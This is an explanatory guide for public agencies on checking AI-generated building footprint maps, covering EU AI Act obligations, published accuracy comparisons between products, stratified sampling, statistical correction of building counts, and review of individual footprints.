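When a decision is urgent and can be corrected later, an agency should act without waiting to verify the map. Balogun and colleagues call global building products valuable where official data is limited, and recommend local validation "where necessary". Tax bills, demolitions and refusals of aid are different, because the map is used to take something away from a person, and a delay of a few weeks mostly protects that person. Even urgent help rarely has to wait for a check, since one person can check sample squares while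 others load the trucks.

The lack of another map is also a strong reason to check the AI-generated one soon after using it. A clerk in a town with a good register is likely to notice a missing street, but without a register the agency may never notice the omission. A hamlet left off the map can then miss this round of aid and every later round that relies on the same map.

Staff cannot check building footprints and deliver aid at the same time, and in a war zone there may be no recent image and no safe way to visit. An agency in that position cannot meet the minimum for decisions about named houses. It can still use the map to plan, but it should choose recipients another way, such as by letting people register themselves.

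### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of this duty. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

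Article 14 does not specify how many outputs a person must check. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and it allows exceptions even there. A second official's signature on a demolition notice is therefore a sensible precaution, but Article 14 does not require it.

For most software, the class depends on the purpose the provider intends. *Annex III* of the Act lists the high-risk purposes, and mapping, population estimates, land registration and property tax are not among them. The closest entries concern essential public benefits and the dispatch of emergency services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for both. None involves building footprints, but they suggest how the rules would apply:

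| Purpose of the AI system | Probable class |
|---|---|
| Estimating population or producing building statistics | Not high-risk, because Annex III does not list it |
| Identifying flood-prone areas in general | Not high-risk, because it does not direct emergency teams |
| Recommending where to send firefighters or rescue teams | High-risk |
| Preparing risk data that analysts and a commander confirm before they position teams in advance | Exempt, as preparatory work |
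| Assessing whether a person qualifies for essential public assistance | High-risk |
| Pricing flood insurance for a home | Not high-risk, because the insurance entry covers only life and health |
| Drawing up a land register or property tax roll | Not high-risk, because Annex III does not list it |

An explanatory passage in the version of the Act published by the Council of the EU excludes systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the high-risk class for law enforcement.

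A provider cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The exemption for preparatory work depends on what the system does, although the reviewer's role can help show that its task is preparatory. The draft also treats linked AI systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A building detector configured to feed an AI program that ranks families for housing aid would probably be high-risk along with that program. It is less clear how this applies to an agency that only downloads finished outlines without running the model. The draft is not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

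None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the duties began to apply. Other existing systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly.

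The EU AI Act governs AI systems sold or used in the EU, so it will rarely bind a ministry in Africa or Asia, where many data-scarce regions are. Even in Europe, a land agency could add unchecked building footprints to its register without breaching Article 14 on human oversight, although other laws may protect the property's owner. Agencies therefore have to write most of their checking rules themselves.

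ISO 19157, the international standard for describing the quality of geographic data, distinguishes errors of commission, which include false footprints, from errors of omission, which include missed buildings. It also covers accuracy of position and time. It sets no minimum quality, so the user must judge fitness for use, meaning whether the data is good enough for a particular purpose. An agency should write down its requirement before it sees any results, for example "built area within 10% of the true figure in every district". Otherwise, it will be tempted to accept whatever accuracy the map achieves.

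## Finding where the footprints are likely to be wrong

Before examining any buildings, an agency can use published accuracy studies, image dates and other free maps to identify where a building map is likely to be inaccurate. It can then sort the district's map squares into strata, which are groups likely to have similar errors, and sample each group separately. This desk screening does not itself measure the map's error.

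Suppose an informal settlement takes up 2% of a district's squares. A random sample of 200 squares from the whole district would include only about four from the settlement, too few to learn much about the map's accuracy there. If the settlement is its own stratum, the agency can choose to examine 40 squares there.

### Errors by region and density

Lahrichi and colleagues' test of four products shows most clearly how errors vary around the world. Their reference data is a public collection of 128,000 small satellite images, with pixels of about half a metre, from every inhabited continent except Europe. Thirty analysts outlined the buildings and reviewed their own work, then each other's, before an expert made the final check. More than half of the images contain no buildings, so the test also covers empty land.

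Converting a grid product to another grid adds error, so the researchers compared the products on three grids. GHSL's cell errors came to 48% of the true built area on its own 100 m grid, but 77% on TEMPO's 77 m grid. The Global Building Atlas consists of polygons, which can be measured on any grid, and its errors rose only from 32% to 34%. A ministry that converts a grid product to its own planning zones is likely to add some error too.

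On all three grids, the Atlas had the smallest cell errors, TEMPO had the most accurate total and GHSL did worst on both. The breakdown by place uses only TEMPO's grid. It shows how far each product's total built area was above or below the reference:

| Where | TEMPO | GHSL | Global Building Atlas | Overture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | +14% | +131% | +2% | 0% |
| Asia | −11% | +10% | −21% | −37% |
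| North America | −3% | +41% | −4% | −5% |
| Oceania | −3% | +20% | −5% | −5% |
| South America | −8% | +8% | +2% | −13% |
| Sparse rural areas (under 50 people per km²) | −3% | +37% | −12% | −18% |
| Dense urban areas (1,500 or more people per km²) | −13% | +15% | −14% | −25% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | +19% | +106% | +16% | +18% |
| Low-income countries | −11% | +32% | −16% | −24% |

GHSL's R² in Africa was −0.37, so assigning every cell the average built area would have been more accurate than using GHSL's estimates. An African agency should correct GHSL's built area locally before using it as an absolute figure.

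Three of the four products were also less reliable in dense cities. Between moderately dense and dense urban areas, R² fell from 0.80 to 0.69 for TEMPO, from 0.75 to 0.64 for the Atlas and from 0.67 to 0.46 for Overture. GHSL had its highest R² in dense cities, but at 0.41 it was the lowest of the four products there.

An accurate regional total can hide large errors. Overture's total was almost exactly right for Africa, but 24% too low for low-income countries and 18% too high for lower-middle-income ones. Africa has many countries in both groups, so shortfalls in some may cancel out excesses in others.

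### Why one study finds Overture too low and another too high

Lahrichi and colleagues found that Overture's built area was 20% too low overall, while Balogun and colleagues found it 9% too high in the World Bank benchmark. Both results can be correct because the two teams averaged differently, tested different places and used different reference data.

Lahrichi and colleagues added up the built area in all their cells, so places with many buildings counted most. Balogun and colleagues took the median across study areas, so a small town counted as much as a large city. Suppose a map underestimates built area by 30% in a city with 10 km² of buildings and overestimates it by 10% in two towns with 1 km² each. The combined total is 23% too low, but the median bias is a 10% overestimate.

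Overture's bias also varies so much between regions that a test with a different mix of countries would give a different overall figure.

The reference data probably widened the gap. Lahrichi and colleagues' outlines include visible walls, which makes Overture's area look too small, while buildings missing from some of the World Bank's reference maps may make it look too large. Clouds also made Overture's area look larger by hiding buildings that analysts would otherwise have outlined.

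An agency should not use either figure to correct Overture's total. Until it has checked its own district, it should assume that the total could be too high or too low by a fifth or more.

### Small buildings and scattered settlements

A user can see the size of each footprint without any reference data, and it is a useful warning sign. In the World Bank benchmark, the footprints that matched no real building tended to be smaller than those that did:

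| Product | Median size of matched footprints | Median size of false footprints | Median size of missed buildings | False share of footprints of 20–40 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | 87 m² | 71 m² | 87 m² | 71% |
| Global Building Atlas | 98 m² | 72 m² | 63 m² | 81% |
| 3D-GloBFP | 116 m² | 58 m² | 75 m² | 78% |

Many small footprints may be real huts mapped slightly out of place, so the last column does not mean that three quarters of them are rocks or shadows. Deleting all the small footprints would remove many real homes, most of them probably belonging to poor families. It makes more sense to group the squares where small footprints are common and examine more of those squares.

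The buildings Overture missed were typically as large as the ones it found, whereas the Atlas mostly missed smaller ones. Size is therefore a poor guide to what Overture misses. Surplus small polygons distort a building count more than a total area, so an agency that multiplies the number of buildings by household size should pay particular attention to them.

Balogun and colleagues also scored each square kilometre separately. The grid products did worst in squares with fewer than 20 buildings and best in those with more than 300. Their F1 scores had a rank correlation with building density of 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that a denser square always scored higher. Density mattered less for the polygon products, although the Atlas and 3D-GloBFP did worse where most buildings were smaller than 80 m².

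Lahrichi and colleagues found instead that most products are weaker in dense cities, but they measured how much building each cell contains, which is harder where houses are packed together. Balogun and colleagues' F1 depends on whether a cell contains any building, which is easy to get right in a city. If 90 of 100 cells contain buildings, a map that marks every cell as built gets an F1 of 0.95. If only five do, the same map gets about 0.10. An agency should therefore check scattered settlements for mapped buildings that don't exist and real ones that are missing, and check dense settlements for errors in the number of buildings and how much land they cover.

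### Image dates

A map can look wrong because the reference data is older than the map. Balogun and colleagues tested this with WSF Tracker's six-monthly layers. Their main test used the January 2026 layer everywhere. When they switched to the layer closest in date to each reference image, F1 rose by 0.060 on average (median 0.037, maximum 0.351). Later layers included more of the real buildings but had lower precision, because houses built after the reference image counted as false positives.

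Anyone who checks footprints against an old image should expect some correct footprints to look false. The test that showed this could not be repeated for every product, so the size of the effect in the others is unknown.

The more common problem when an agency uses a map is that the footprints themselves are out of date. Ecopia, a company that licenses its African footprints mainly for humanitarian work, gives an image date for each building. Users can look up dates for Google's data with the historical imagery tool in Google Earth Pro, but Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues (2024) say in *Building footprint data for countries in Africa* that this is practical only for small areas.

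An agency can check a whole district by comparing its footprints with a dated grid. If WSF Tracker shows that a square became built-up in 2024 but the footprint map is empty there, the footprints are probably out of date. The agency should look for change that persists over several layers. In *High Spatial Resolution Building Characteristics for the Global South*, Priyatikanto, Chamberlain and colleagues (2026) found large fluctuations in Google's yearly building data, so a jump in a single year may not be real.

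### Where products disagree

Comparing one product with another is quick and needs no reference data. Chamberlain and colleagues did this across Africa for footprints from Google, Microsoft, Ecopia and OpenStreetMap. For each pair, they calculated the IoU of grid cells marked as built, each about 100 m wide, rather than of individual outlines. The median IoU was 0.60 for Google and Ecopia, 0.33 for pairs that included Microsoft and 0.21 for pairs that included OpenStreetMap.

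Much of the disagreement came from gaps in coverage. Microsoft's January 2023 version had no footprints for Kinshasa and only 2.2 million buildings in the Ethiopian region of Oromia, where Google had 14.8 million. Microsoft has since rebuilt its dataset, so users should check the current version. Microsoft also publishes a coverage file that distinguishes areas its model never processed from areas where the model found no buildings.

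The three machine-made products generally agreed more closely in towns than in rural areas. In Southern Africa, the median overlap between pairs of products was 0.65 in rural areas and 0.94 in urban centres.

Sekara, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, compared settlement maps from Google, Meta and Microsoft in 44 African countries. They found that geography and socioeconomic conditions affect how well the maps agree, but that the pattern varies greatly between countries. An agency should therefore not assume that its own map has the same weak spots as a neighbouring country's.

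Sekara and colleagues' 2024 preprint, an earlier version of their study, used data from Google, Meta and the mapping programme GRID3 in 42 countries. The average overlap was 0.43. In Mozambique, it was 0.87 in the capital, Maputo, but 0.12 in Cabo Delgado, the country's poorest region. Missing data, rather than poverty, may be the main reason for the low figure in Cabo Delgado. Google leaves out conflict zones, and Chamberlain and colleagues found a clear gap in its data for the region. An agency should rule out missing data before it attributes low overlap to the model or the type of housing.

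The preprint also includes two tests that help to explain a disagreement:

- **Compare the sizes of the maps.** If one map has 100 built cells and another has 1,000, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if all 100 are in the right place. In Rwanda, the overlap was 0.57 out of a possible 0.64, so most of the disagreement was about how much land is settled. GRID3 counts land around the buildings too, which explains part of this. In Madagascar, the overlap was only 0.31 out of a possible 0.56, so the maps also disagreed about where settlements are.
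- **Use larger cells.** In Burundi, doubling the cell width to about 200 m raised the overlap from 0.45 to 0.64, which suggests that many of the differences were local. In Djibouti and Gabon, large disagreements remained even with cells 3 km wide. An agency that finds this pattern should suspect that one map has missed whole settlements.

Footprint data can also be unreliable in parts of cities. For Quito, Google's data contains 101 km² of buildings and OpenStreetMap's contains 15 km², according to *Narrowing the gap for city building height predictions*. The same study found that Microsoft's data left out Mukuru, an informal settlement in Nairobi, while Google's included it and OpenStreetMap's covered part of it. *Exposed yet unmapped* compared Google's data with GHSL in Nairobi. The two datasets agreed in medium-density areas, but GHSL showed less built-up area than Google's data in Mukuru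 and more at the edge of the city.

These differences can change who receives a service. Chamberlain, Pollard and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of building footprint dataset choice for health programme planning*, applied the rules from recent malaria spraying campaigns in Zambia to four footprint products. The number of settlements that qualified as priorities varied by more than 230% between products, and the differences were largest in rural areas.

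### Why agreement is not accuracy

If one map shows a building in a grid cell and another does not, one of them is wrong, unless the maps differ in date or in what they count as a building. Maps that agree can also be wrong. Suppose a district has 800 houses with metal roofs and 200 with thatched roofs, and two models each find all the metal roofs but none of the thatched ones. Their maps would agree, but both would miss a fifth of the houses.

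Disagreement can also come from a poor reference map. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared machine-made footprints with OpenStreetMap in five cities. The average IoU between overlapping outlines was 0.84 for Microsoft's data in Houston, 0.56 in Accra, 0.52 in Nairobi and 0.46 in Caracas. It was 0.68 in Berlin, for a dataset that combines Google's and Microsoft's footprints.

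In Caracas, only 3.5% of Microsoft's footprints overlapped a building in OpenStreetMap. OpenStreetMap had 12,395 buildings there, while Microsoft had 179,303. Even if every OpenStreetMap building had matched a different footprint, the share would have been only 6.9%. The low overlap is therefore better evidence of gaps in OpenStreetMap than of errors in Microsoft's footprints.

Agreement between two maps is even weaker evidence when they share a source, as Overture and some of the World Bank's reference data do. Overture scored higher against the reference data from OpenStreetMap than against the separately drawn outlines from the SpaceNet competition, even though the SpaceNet threshold was more lenient. Balogun and colleagues say that shared outlines may explain part of this gap, although the places and drawing rules also differed.

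OpenBuildingMap, another merged dataset, takes 59% of its buildings from Google, 23% from OpenStreetMap and 18% from Microsoft, according to *From Footprints to Functions* (Oostwegel, Schorlemmer and Guéguen, 2025). Comparing it with Google's map would therefore mostly compare Google's data with itself.

Products can also be related through their training data. Lahrichi and colleagues explain that Microsoft trained TEMPO partly on Overture and Google's yearly data, while GHSL's model was trained partly on Facebook, Microsoft and OpenStreetMap data. If the training maps often missed a certain kind of house, the new model may have learned to miss it too. Comparing Google's footprints with Microsoft's or Ecopia's is more informative, because each company ran its own model. Even these models may miss the same kinds of buildings, since they all work from satellite images.

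### A screening checklist

The checks below need only a computer and free data. The thresholds for density and small buildings come from the World Bank benchmark, but the threshold for disagreement is a judgement that an agency can adjust.

| What to check | How to check it | What to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Look at the producer's coverage file, if there is one, and at a second product | Squares with no footprints where the second product shows buildings |
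| Image date | Compare the footprints with a dated grid, and list recent floods, fires and evictions | Squares that have changed since the likely image date |
| Building size | Calculate the median footprint size in each square | Squares where most footprints are smaller than 80 m² |
| Density | Count the footprints per square kilometre | Areas with fewer than 20, and areas with more than 300 |
| Settlement type | Ask the council and residents' groups for lists of informal settlements and camps | Every settlement on the lists, even if the map shows nothing there |
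| Shared sources | Read each product's documentation, including what its model learned from | Products too closely related to count as separate evidence |
| Disagreement | Compare counts from two products with few sources in common | Squares where one count is at least twice the other |

Using every combination of flags would create dozens of tiny strata. Six are usually enough, and the agency can put each square in the first one that fits:

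1. Informal settlements and camps.
2. Squares where the products disagree, or that have changed since the likely image date.
3. Scattered settlements and areas of mostly small buildings.
4. Dense urban areas.
5. Other squares with footprints.
6. Squares that look empty in every product.

The agency should also sample the last two strata. A hamlet of thatched houses could be missing from every map, in which case the maps would all agree that its square is empty.

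## Drawing a check sample and correcting the totals

Sorting map squares into strata shows where errors are likely, but to measure the errors, people have to look at randomly chosen places and record which buildings are really there. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) call a map without such an assessment "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis" in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, a protocol endorsed by the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites. They wrote it for maps of forest, cropland and other land cover, but the same statistics work for buildings.

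The examples below use one invented district. It has 10,000 map squares, each 100 m wide, and its map contains 50,000 footprints.

### Why one sample is not enough

Reviewers can estimate how many footprints are false by checking a random sample. They look at each sampled footprint in a better image and record whether it matches a real building. If 197 of 246 match, precision is about 0.80.

A sample of mapped footprints can't include buildings the map missed, so the agency also needs a random sample of map squares, including squares where the map shows no buildings. Reviewers trace every building they can find in each square and compare their tracing with the map to estimate how complete the map is.

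A separate footprint sample usually gives a better estimate of precision for the money than the footprints in the traced squares, because footprints in the same square often share errors and checking a footprint takes far less time than tracing a square. An agency could still estimate precision from the traced squares alone.

Both have to be probability samples, in which every footprint or square has a known chance of selection above zero. Squares near a road are easy to visit, but they reveal little about villages far from one. Two less obvious mistakes also distort the chances:

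- **Selecting footprints by dropping random points on the map.** A 300 m² roof is ten times as likely to contain a point as a 30 m² hut. The agency should number the footprints and draw random numbers instead.
- **Moving or discarding selected squares because they are close together.** Tyukavina and colleagues explain that a random sample needs no minimum spacing, and that ad hoc changes can make the chances of selection impossible to work out.

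### How many footprints to check

The usual formula for the number of footprints is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the precision the agency expects and d is the margin of error it will accept. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the agency drew many samples this way and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision.

For an expected precision of 0.80 and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² = 245.9, or 246 footprints. Smaller margins quickly become expensive:

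| Expected precision | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |
| 0.80 | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 0.90 | 139 | 385 | 865 |

An agency with no idea what precision to expect can use 0.50, which gives the largest sample.

The formula leaves out the size of the district because accuracy depends on how many footprints reviewers check and hardly depends on what share of the total they are. A sample of 246 is as informative about 5 million footprints as about 50,000. When reviewers check a large share of a small area, however, the finite-population correction multiplies the variance (the square of the typical error) by 1 − n/N, where N is the number of footprints in the area. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) includes the same correction in its estimates of how many buildings a disaster has damaged.

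The formula assumes that the agency selects footprints one by one from the whole district. It still holds if errors bunch together on the map. But reviewers often save time by checking several footprints in each selected square, and because errors in the same square are often related, each extra footprint then adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

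Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of footprints checked per square and r is the correlation between errors in the same square. With m = 11 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 2, so the agency needs about 492 footprints in 45 squares. Few agencies know r beforehand, so doubling the sample is reasonable until a small pilot gives a better estimate.

### Strata and weights

When an agency samples some strata more heavily than others, it has to correct for the imbalance in its calculations. It weights each sampled square by the number of squares that square represents.

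Suppose 200 of the district's 10,000 squares lie in an informal settlement. Reviewers trace 50 squares there and 140 of the other 9,800, so the weights are 200/50 = 4 and 9,800/140 = 70. They find an average of 12 missed buildings per square in the settlement and 1.5 elsewhere. The estimated number of missed buildings is:

(50 × 12 × 4) + (140 × 1.5 × 70) = 2,400 + 14,700 = 17,100

Without the weights, the average across all 190 traced squares would be about 4.3 missed buildings per square, which would imply 42,600 in the district. An agency should therefore record how it chose each square. In *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, Shirota (2026) notes that a weighted correction is unbiased when the chances of selection are known, even if neighbouring errors are related. If those chances are unknown, a bias can remain that the usual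 margin of error does not reflect.

Tyukavina and colleagues consider 50 units per stratum a reasonable minimum. If precision in a stratum is 0.90, an estimate from a sample of 50 will typically differ from the true figure by about 4 percentage points (the standard error).

How to divide the remaining squares among the strata depends on the purpose. For estimating a total, the most efficient division gives more squares to strata that are large or have widely varying results. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) warns that a sample designed to measure the precision of a mapped class may be poor for estimating its area. An agency that mostly checks squares full of footprints will get a poor estimate of how many buildings the map missed, even though it measures false footprints well.

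Strata that look empty need particular care. In the protocol's worked example, on forest loss in Nepal, a pilot of 100 units found no loss in the core of the stable forest. The efficiency formula then assigned that stratum no units, so the protocol replaced the zero with a tiny proportion to keep some units there. Finding no errors in a sample also does not rule out errors in the rest of the stratum. If reviewers trace 50 empty-looking squares and find no buildings, up to 4.5% of such squares could still contain some, at 95% confidence, which is 225 squares in a stratum of 5,000.

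### Correcting a count with precision and completeness

The district has 50,000 footprints. If precision is 0.80, 40,000 of them match real buildings. If completeness is 0.70, those 40,000 are 70% of all the real buildings, so the district has 40,000 / 0.70 = 57,143, or about 57,100. This rearranges the formula for the count ratio:

Real buildings = footprints × precision / completeness

Adding and subtracting the errors gives the same answer. Removing 10,000 false footprints from 50,000 and adding 17,100 missed buildings also makes 57,100.

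The corrected count needs an interval, because both rates come from samples. A precision of 0.80 from 246 footprints has a standard error of 0.0255. Suppose the standard error of completeness is 0.03, calculated from how much the traced squares differ from one another. If the agency drew the two samples independently, it can combine the errors as shares of their estimates:

√((0.0255 / 0.80)² + (0.03 / 0.70)²) = 0.053

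Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10.5%. That puts the district's total between about 51,000 and 63,000 buildings, so the map's count of 50,000 is probably too low.

This method works only if both groups of reviewers use the same definition of a match. Suppose one in ten of the district's houses has a footprint a few metres out of place. The people checking footprints accept these as real, but the people tracing squares count those houses as missed. Completeness then falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while precision stays at 0.80, and the corrected count rises to 66,700.

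Merged and split buildings cause a similar problem. If 1,000 houses stand in pairs and the map draws one polygon over each pair, a reviewer who checks the polygons will find a building under every one, and a reviewer who traces the squares will find a polygon over every house. Precision and completeness will both be 1, so the formula will give 500 houses, half the true number. If the map instead splits each house into two polygons, the same method will give 2,000.

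One solution is to match each polygon to at most one house and each house to at most one polygon. For the merged pairs, completeness then drops to 0.5 and the formula gives the correct total of 1,000. An easier rule for reviewers is to record how many buildings each sampled polygon represents: 2 for a merged pair, 0.5 for half of a split house and 0 for a rock. The average of these numbers replaces precision in the formula, and completeness becomes the share of real buildings that at least one polygon represents.

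### Correcting the total directly

An agency that only needs a total can avoid matching altogether. For each traced square, it subtracts the number of footprints from the number of real buildings. It then uses the difference estimator:

Corrected total = map total + number of squares × average error per sampled square

Suppose reviewers trace the buildings in 200 squares, chosen at random from the district's 10,000, and find 142 more than the map shows there. The map undercounts by an average of 0.71 buildings per square, so the corrected total is the mapped 50,000 plus 10,000 × 0.71, or 57,100. If the sample is stratified, the agency does this calculation for each stratum and adds up the results.

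Merged and split buildings need no special treatment here. Two houses mapped as one polygon add 1 to the error for their square. A house mapped 4 m out of place adds nothing, unless it crosses into the next square. The agency can assign every building and every footprint to the square that contains its centre, so that those on an edge are counted in only one square. The method also works for built area, with square metres in place of buildings.

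The margin of error depends on how much the errors vary between squares. If their standard deviation is 4 buildings, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 10,000 × 4 / √200, or about 5,500 buildings, and the interval runs from 51,600 to 62,600.

The same formula, turned round, gives the number of squares to trace:

n = (1.96 × N × S / D)²

N is the number of squares in the district, S is the standard deviation of the errors, and D is the acceptable margin in buildings. This district requires a sample of about 190 squares for a margin of 10% and about 750 for a margin of 5%. A pilot of a few dozen squares can give a rough estimate of S.

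### Prediction-powered inference

Machine learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). It combines a large set of AI predictions with a small set of human measurements. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI formula for an average is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. A statistics office that runs household surveys may therefore have staff who know how to use it.

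The estimator is unbiased however poor the predictions are, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) points out. If the map shows too many buildings, the correction estimates the excess from the sampled squares and subtracts it. This requires keeping the check sample out of the model's training data. An agency that retrains the detector on its traced squares should not use them to correct the new map, because the model may do better on those squares than elsewhere.

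Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, use a simulation to show why even a map that looks accurate needs correcting. They added errors to a crop map of Iowa in which maize covered 35% of the land. One of the degraded maps was still 86% accurate, but counting its pixels put maize at only 21% of the land. PPI with 100 correctly labelled points brought the estimates back to around 35%.

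### When the map improves on the sample alone

The agency could also ignore the map, multiply the average number of buildings in its traced squares by 10,000, and get an unbiased total. Using the map improves this estimate only by reducing its margin of error, which happens when the map's errors vary less between squares than the real numbers of buildings do.

In the district, the map's errors have a standard deviation of 4 buildings per square, and correcting the map with 200 traced squares gives a margin of about 5,500 buildings. If the true counts per square have a standard deviation of 10, the same sample without the map gives a margin of about 13,900. Matching the corrected map's margin would then take 1,250 traced squares.

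Gains on real data can be smaller. Lu and colleagues estimated deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 1,386 reference points and a satellite map. With PPI, the map made the sample as informative as one 1.8 times its size. Adding strata raised this to about 2.4 times. In the Iowa simulation, 100 points with the map were as informative as 578 without it when the map had little noise, but the map added nothing when it was pure noise.

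A map that closely follows the real pattern of buildings can still make the estimate worse if it greatly overstates their area. WSF Tracker showed about 2.8 m² of built-up land for every 1 m² of building in the World Bank benchmark. If that ratio held in every square, the map's error would be 1.8 times the real built area. The errors would then vary more than the real areas, and the difference estimator would have a wider margin of error than the sample alone.

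The solution is to give the map a weight. Survey statisticians call this the regression estimator, and PPI researchers call their version PPI++:

Corrected total = number of squares × (A + w × (B − C))

- A is the average number of real buildings in the sampled squares.
- B is the map's average across all squares.
- C is the map's average in the sampled squares.
- w is the weight given to the map.

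A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves the map out of the estimate. If a map always shows 2.8 times the real area, a weight of 1/2.8 corrects the scale exactly.

With the best weight, the gain depends only on the correlation between the mapped and real numbers. At a correlation of 0.9, 200 traced squares give about the same precision as 1,050 would without the map, and at 0.5, about the same as 270. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) similarly concludes that modestly accurate predictions can still help in opinion surveys when they are cheap and each real answer is expensive.

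The agency has to estimate the best weight from its sample, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a weighted correction beats the sample alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.10 for 200 squares but 0.35 for 20. Tyukavina and colleagues add that the regression estimator is slightly biased in small samples, while the difference estimator is unbiased at any size. With only a few dozen squares and a map whose scale is about right, a fixed weight of 1 is safer.

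### Using the map to choose the squares

A map can also help decide which squares to sample. *IS-COUNT* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the number of buildings in the United States and Africa by sampling more heavily where other data suggested there were more buildings. Some of these counts needed as few as 0.01% of the satellite images a full count would use.

Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, selected image tiles to check, giving each tile a chance proportional to the number of objects the AI detector found there. They then multiplied the detector's total by the average ratio of true to detected objects in the sampled tiles. In a test on buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, the detector's unchecked total was about 136% too high. To reduce the typical error to 20%, the method needed about a third as many tiles as simple random sampling.

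If tiles are sampled in proportion to the number of buildings detected, a tile where the detector finds nothing has no chance of selection. The agency therefore has to add a small amount to every tile's count, or it will never find the hamlets missing from the map. The confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In a companion test on counting birds, intervals meant to contain the true count 95% of the time did so at most about 80% of the time. An agency without a statistician is better off with ordinary stratified sampling.

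### When the reviewers are wrong

All these formulas assume the reviewers' answers are correct. Suppose reviewers misjudge 5% of real buildings and 5% of false footprints. If the true precision is 0.80, they will measure 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. Checking more footprints does not remove this error of 3 percentage points.

The effect is much worse for rare things. Suppose 1% of 5,000 empty-looking squares contain a missed building, and reviewers wrongly see a building in 5% of the squares that have none. They will report buildings in about 295 squares (5.9%) instead of 50. Someone should therefore recheck every building that reviewers report in an empty-looking stratum, and a random sample of the squares they called empty.

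Tyukavina and colleagues cite a simulation in which 100 reference points that were 99% correct gave a better estimate of accuracy than 10,000 points that were 95% correct. Past a certain sample size, money is better spent on sharper images, clearer labelling rules and second opinions than on more points, whoever does the labelling. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend that several people label each place independently and then discuss their disagreements. Doubtful cases should stay in the sample with a note, because leaving them out would remove the places where the map is most likely to be wrong.

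Reviewers can also repeat the map's errors. If they see its outlines first, they may accept a doubtful one or overlook a house that has none, so they should trace the buildings in each square before they see the outlines. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014), a standard guide, advises using reference data of higher quality than the map. For thatched houses that blend into the ground, that may mean a field visit, since a reviewer looking at the same image as the model could miss the same houses.

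### Agreeing the acceptance rule first

Before anyone examines a footprint, the agency should write down the area, the measure, the required accuracy, the sample size, the definition of a match and what will happen if the result is unclear. The map should pass only if the whole interval around the estimate meets the requirement. If the required precision is at least 0.75, an estimate of 0.80 with a margin of 0.05 just passes. An estimate of 0.78 with the same margin would be inconclusive, because the true precision could be 0.73.

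Suppose the district requires the count to be within 10% of the true number. The difference estimator gives a range of 51,600 to 62,600 for the true number, so the map's count of 50,000 is between 3% and 20% too low and could either meet or miss the requirement. The corrected total of 57,100 has a margin of error of just under 10%, so the agency can meet the requirement by using that figure instead.

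If the result is unclear, the agency can enlarge the sample once, by a number of squares it fixed in advance. It should not keep adding squares until the map passes, because each new check gives a bad map another chance to pass by luck.

A pass applies only to the area the agency sampled, so it does not cover the northern hills if clouds kept reviewers from checking any squares there. A district's average correction can also be badly wrong for one part of the district. An average correction of 0.71 buildings per square would add only 142 buildings to the informal settlement, where the map misses about 2,400. Mozer describes the same problem in experiments that apply one average correction to two groups with different errors, and notes that a larger sample does not reduce the bias.

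Small areas need their own samples. If a district has 40 villages of equal size, 200 random squares will include only about five per village. If errors vary as much within a village as they do across the district, the margin of error for one village's total would be about 60% of its buildings.

After 246 footprints are checked, 49,754 remain unexamined, and about 10,000 of those are probably false. The sample cannot show which ones, so even in a district that passes every test, it cannot confirm that a particular unchecked footprint is someone's house.

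## Sorting individual footprints for human review

An agency that needs to know which footprints are false, not only how many, has to judge them one by one. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 417 hours to check the district's 50,000 footprints. Triage reduces this work by having software sort the footprints into those to accept, those to reject and those for a person to review.

The software can sort footprints using the detector's confidence score, the shape of each outline, or a second model trained on footprints that people have already judged. Each method misses different errors.

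### Confidence scores

Google gives every footprint a confidence score between 0.65 and 1, and leaves out detections that scored lower. Sirko and colleagues calculated the score by averaging the model's ratings of the pixels inside each detected building. The score therefore measures how much the pixels look like part of a building, not whether the outline is right. A polygon that merges two houses can score high because nearly all its pixels show a roof.

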